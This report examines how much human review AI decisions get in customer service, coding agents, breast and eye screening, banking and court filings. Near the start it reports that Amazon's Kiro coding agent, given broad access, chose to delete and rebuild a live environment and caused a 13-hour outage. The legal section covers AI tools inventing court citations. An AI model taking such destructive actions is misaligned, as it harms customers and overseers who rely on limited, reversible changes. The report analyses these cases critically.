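Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant kept most of its work, and by November 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, so press reports of a retreat from AI were misleading.

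In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that shows cloud customers their costs, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blamed human error, saying an engineer had broader access than intended. It also said that the interruption affected one service in one region and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Even so, it began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

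Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The access was too broad, and the agent used it in a way few engineers would have chosen. When a company gives an agent an employee's permissions, it also loses the employee's reluctance to delete a working system, a safeguard it may never have noticed.

### Whether one failure damages trust in AI generally

All four companies kept using AI. Replit and Amazon put a barrier or a second person in front of live systems, while Klarna and Commonwealth Bank kept people available for customers. Utah also responded narrowly, removing a heart drug but leaving blood-pressure tablets on the list. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity supports such narrow responses, because an agent that mishandles a database may still write good tests.

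The four cases were chosen because they became public, so they cannot show what companies usually do, and they would not include a company that quietly abandoned AI after a failure. Companies may also react too little. In IBM's survey, most companies whose leaders had heard of an AI incident did not change their AI policy.

Outsiders probably generalise from a failure more than the companies do. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a bank's voice bot cannot know whether the fault lies in the model, the bank's data or the bank's setup, so distrust of all such bots is understandable. The experiments on algorithm aversion did not test whether people who had seen one model err then distrusted others, so they cannot confirm or rule this out.

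Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026, after a dispute over an earlier product changed the conditions for others. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. August AI will renew prescriptions in another of the new pilots, which starts with lower-risk drugs and has clearer liability terms and outside evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI must meet these requirements because of objections to a competitor.

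The most convincing repair makes the same failure impossible or much harder, as separate databases do. An apology or a promise that the next model will be more careful leaves the customer facing the same risk. Where no such barrier exists, as with a misjudged prescription, the supplier has to build a new record, and the count of error-free cases for the rule of three restarts at zero for the task that failed. If the shop's agent pays 300 refunds to the wrong accounts, the shop could again require prior approval for changes of bank details until the corrected agent has handled 3,000 of them without an error, and still let it refund cracked kettles to the original card.

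To do that, the shop needs employees who can still process refunds. A company that dismisses them as soon as the agent passes its trial makes its decision irreversible, as Commonwealth Bank nearly did.

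## Human review in medicine, finance and legal practice

Utah's prescription pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better or worse than they would have with doctors alone. A Swedish trial of breast screening had one, and its results are the best evidence so far on how to divide high-risk work between people and AI. Evidence from finance and law is more limited, but both fields have had to decide where to involve a person when an error could lose someone a loan or a lawsuit.

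### How the Swedish breast-screening trial worked

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), run from Lund University, tested whether AI could decide which scans need the second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

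1. The AI system gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads a scan that scores 1 to 9. Two radiologists read a scan that scores 10, as about 7% did.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. On scans that score 8 or more, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but these marks stay hidden until the radiologist has finished reading the scan without them.
4. The system flags roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
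5. If a case is difficult, two radiologists meet and decide together.

A radiologist read every scan, and the AI could not recall or clear anyone by itself. It determined only whether a second radiologist also read the scan. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

The researchers deliberately showed the score early so that radiologists would look harder at high-scoring scans and be slower to recall women with low scores. They used the AI's influence on human judgement, which is usually a danger, to direct attention to where cancer was more common.

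### What the trial found

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a mammography screening trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers helps only if those cancers would otherwise have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with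 AI and 1.76 without it.

That difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts but overstates the statistical evidence.

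Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group did not have more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that most often lead to needless treatment. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

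The radiologists' frequent disagreement with the AI is the clearest sign that they mattered. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had flagged as riskiest, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have led to about 3,800 recalls, compared with the actual 1,110 in the whole group. However, the trial had no group assessed by AI alone, so it cannot show how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

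Other countries have had similar results with weaker study designs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of screening research, reports that the cancer detection rate in a German study of 463,094 women was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and that Denmark's programme cut radiologists' workload by a third. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* explains that the saving depends largely on the score at which a programme chooses to use a second reader, so a hospital cannot expect a 44% saving just by buying the software.

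Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Kristina Lång, who led the trial. These regions are halving the number of people who check most scans. Errors in this field can be fatal, but the best available evidence supports this change.

### An eye test without a clinician

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment prevents most of the vision loss. The system, first called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, works in ordinary doctors' surgeries. A member of staff with a few hours' training photographs both eyes, and the software checks within seconds whether the pictures are good enough. It then reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, in which case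 the patient is sent to an eye specialist. Other patients are advised to repeat the test in 12 months, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity*.

The FDA based its decision partly on a trial with 900 patients, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers finalized the software and discussed the pass marks with the FDA before the trial began.

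| | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the system identified | 85% | 87.2% |
| Patients without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The system missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, but its autonomy was acceptable mainly because of the shortcomings of existing care. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as they should, so for many patients the realistic alternative to the AI was no examination. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found only 33% to 73% of the cases that the same strict standard would have identified. According to Retinal Physician, a professional journal, a later randomised trial among young people with diabetes found that all those offered the AI test on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

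The consequences of an error are also limited. A false alarm leads to a specialist's examination before any treatment. The system found all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. Patients it misses should be tested again a year later, but many do not return.

The manufacturer accepts liability for the system's mistakes by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. Michael Abràmoff, who created the system and led its trial, argues that a family doctor who uses it has handed over the decision and should not be liable for it. Robeznieks reports in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* that this is now the American Medical Association's policy. The policy suits doctors, but it also gives the company that can improve the software a reason to do so.

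The FDA's authorisation covered one product, and similar products can perform very differently. A British evaluation ran eight systems on about 200,000 routine screening visits. The share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If England used these systems to sort its 2.2 million annual screenings, people could skip grading 77% of cases with the best system but only 26% with the worst. In the workflow that British researchers have tested, people still grade every case the software flags and a sample of those it clears. The American system also sends every positive result to a specialist, but it mainly differs in lacking that sample, which would reveal a run of missed cases.

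European regulators have approved another system, ChestLink, that writes reports on normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists, according to Saenz, Harned and colleagues' *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023). Such autonomy is not the general rule, however. In April 2026 the FDA made it easier for companies to sell software for diagnosing skin lesions, but only for use by doctors trained in skin cancer, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*.

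### When AI misleads doctors or weakens their skills

Radiologists in MASAI did well with an AI system that was usually helpful, but bad advice can mislead radiologists. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. A system in clinical use would be wrong far less often, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists are misled in hospitals.

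An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone, but 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI system that had failed to mark them. This is a risk wherever an AI picks out the doubtful cases, because reviewers may treat an unmarked case as safe.

Training does not reliably keep doctors from being misled by faulty AI suggestions. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

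The most widely discussed report of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is how often the doctor finds adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before their centre introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. It also cannot show whether the loss lasts.

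If doctors do lose skill, whether patients are harmed depends on how often the AI is unavailable. In a separate randomised trial, AI support raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the software running may therefore get better results overall, even if its doctors get worse without it. But it can no longer rely on them to fully replace the software when it fails, so it should measure in advance how well they do alone.

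Doctors gained less from AI in open-ended diagnosis than in screening. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helped less with diagnosis because its answers are harder to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the explanation fits the evidence that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

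Doctors who see one patient at a time cannot detect some failures of an AI model. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model made by the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians were in the loop for every alert and could ignore a false one, but they could not see the overall rate of false alerts or learn from the alerts which patients the model had missed. Finding either required a study of all the records together.

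### Card fraud, loans and payments by AI agents

Banks have scored card payments by computer since the early 1990s. When a customer taps a card, the bank's software has a fraction of a second to approve or refuse the payment, so an employee cannot be involved. There are also too many payments for employees to review. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. If its software stops 80% of the fraudulent payments but also blocks 0.2% of the genuine ones, it blocks about 2,400 payments, of which about 2,000 are genuine.

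A bank can use a fraud detection system that is wrong five times out of six when it acts because it can message the customer to ask whether the payment was theirs, and the customer can try again. That error rate would be intolerable in most fields. Here the customer reviews the decision, and knows the answer better than any bank employee would. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the bank can usually refund it. Employees investigate disputes and unusual patterns afterwards.

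A loan decision can wait a few hours or days for human review. A refused applicant may lose a home, and reapplying immediately will not help. The applicant also has a strong claim to know why. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. American lenders must also give refused applicants the main specific reasons for the decision.

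Software can list the reasons for a decision without anyone reconsidering the case, so an explanation does not guarantee a review. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from November 2026, adds a right to ask a person to review an automated assessment. These rights protect the applicant's chance to be heard and to correct an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. They do not depend on evidence that loan officers predict repayment better than software. Loan officers may well predict it worse when both have the same facts.

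Financial firms in Britain say they rarely use fully autonomous AI. In a 2024 survey by their regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counted uses rather than decisions, so a fraud system that judges a million payments a day counts once.

Payments started by an AI agent are as fast as card payments, but the money is much less likely to be recovered. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds at any hour. Before sending one, the bank automatically checks whether the payee's name matches the account. An employee has no time to check anything more, and the bank may be unable to recover the money once it has arrived. British rules address the same risk by allowing time for human review. Since October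 2024, banks there have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer while they investigate.

With agents, the person therefore has to decide before the payment instruction is sent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, allows this in two ways. If the user is present, they sign off on the exact goods and price. If not, they sign a set of limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy within them. The second way is convenient but protects the user only against errors the limits cover. An agent told to spend up to $300 on a flight can still book the wrong date. Only a minority of the organisations in EY's survey let agents start payments.

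### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers who file court documents are already humans in the loop. They have a professional duty to check what the documents say and could lose their licence if they don't. Many have still filed documents citing court decisions that an AI system invented. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported that the database held 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day.

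People without a lawyer account for most of the 1,492 American cases. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of that growth probably comes from judges and opponents checking filings more closely. The database includes warnings as well as punishments. The figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any problem.

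Judges began with modest fines. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after they stood by six court decisions that did not exist. The median amount in American cases where a lawyer's filing led to a payment is still only about $3,000. But the heaviest penalties have become more severe. In June 2026 a federal appeal court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that in November a judge in Massachusetts refused to withdraw sanctions that included removing a lawyer from a case.

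In February 2026 a New York judge ended a trademark case by ruling against a client because of the lawyer's conduct. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 decisions cited in one of the lawyer's briefs did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. When the court asked for an explanation, his reply contained another false citation. In October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the problem.

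Looking up a decision in a legal database takes a minute or two and gives a definite answer, and three AI reviews were no substitute for it. Lawyers failed to make this check for several reasons. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found that 90% of the firms in 114 American cases from 2023 to 2025 were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little help. Many did not know that AI tools invent sources. Others relied on products made for lawyers, although a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Newer models may do better, but lawyers have continued to get into trouble with specialised products in 2026.

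The lawyer responsible for a filing also sometimes has not done the work. In another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out*. One filing still contained the AI's introduction to its "more coherent version of the text". In Delaware, a local lawyer meant to be a second check received the brief at the last minute. The judge fined two colleagues $3,000 but not him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

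The typical fine may be too small to change lawyers' behavior much. Suppose checking 60 citations takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. A lawyer who expects a fine of at most $3,000, and thinks the chance of it is below one in five, saves money on average by not checking. This calculation is bad because it ignores the lawyer's reputation and the client, who can lose the whole case, but a tired lawyer with a deadline may not weigh the risks at all.

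Fabricated decisions cited in briefs come to light because the opposing lawyer wants to discredit the brief and the judge has to rely on it. Few business approvals are reviewed by someone with a similar reason to look for errors. The shop's employee who approves a refund gains nothing by finding fault with it, and neither does anyone else in the shop. Paying the lawyer who reported the false citations, as the New York judge did, strengthens the independent check in court, while another general duty to be careful would probably add little. Courts could also use software to confirm that every cited decision exists, but lawyers would still have to read the decisions, since a real case may not support the brief's point.

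### When higher risk does not bring more review

The human's role in a decision made with AI depends on the size of the possible harm, but just as much on the time available, the chance to correct an error later and the rights of the person affected. An American patient can receive an eye diagnosis from software without a clinician seeing it, while a European whom software refuses a phone contract can demand an explanation, even though blindness is the worse harm.

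| Decision | Time available | What can correct an error | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a mammogram | Days | The next screening, or symptoms | At least one radiologist reads every scan |
| Clearing a diabetic patient's eyes | Minutes | The next test, if the patient returns | No clinician reads the images |
| Blocking a card payment | Under a second | The customer's reply, or a refund | The customer confirms afterwards |
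| Refusing a loan | Hours or days | An appeal with new facts | A reviewer who can change the result |
| Sending an instant transfer | Ten seconds | Very little | The payer decides beforehand |
| Filing a brief | Days or weeks | The opposing lawyer or the judge | A lawyer checks before filing |

Instant transfers are the hardest case for the idea that riskier actions should get more human review. They are nearly irreversible, so the expected-cost rule gives a strong reason to check them, but a person cannot do so in ten seconds. A bank or lawmaker must therefore either slow the payment down, as British rules allow, or limit what anyone can send without a decision made in advance.

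MASAI is a different kind of exception, because there was time for a second radiologist but the programme chose to do without one for most scans. The second reading of a low-scoring scan found too few cancers to justify the work. The trial still assigned radiologists by risk, with two reading the scans most likely to show cancer. The eye test also sends every positive result to a specialist, and banks pick out suspicious payments for investigation. Review usually increases with risk within a single use, but often not between uses. A company that copies another field's approval rule because the stakes look similar may therefore put its reviewer where there is no time to think, or where the reviewer has no information that the software lacks.
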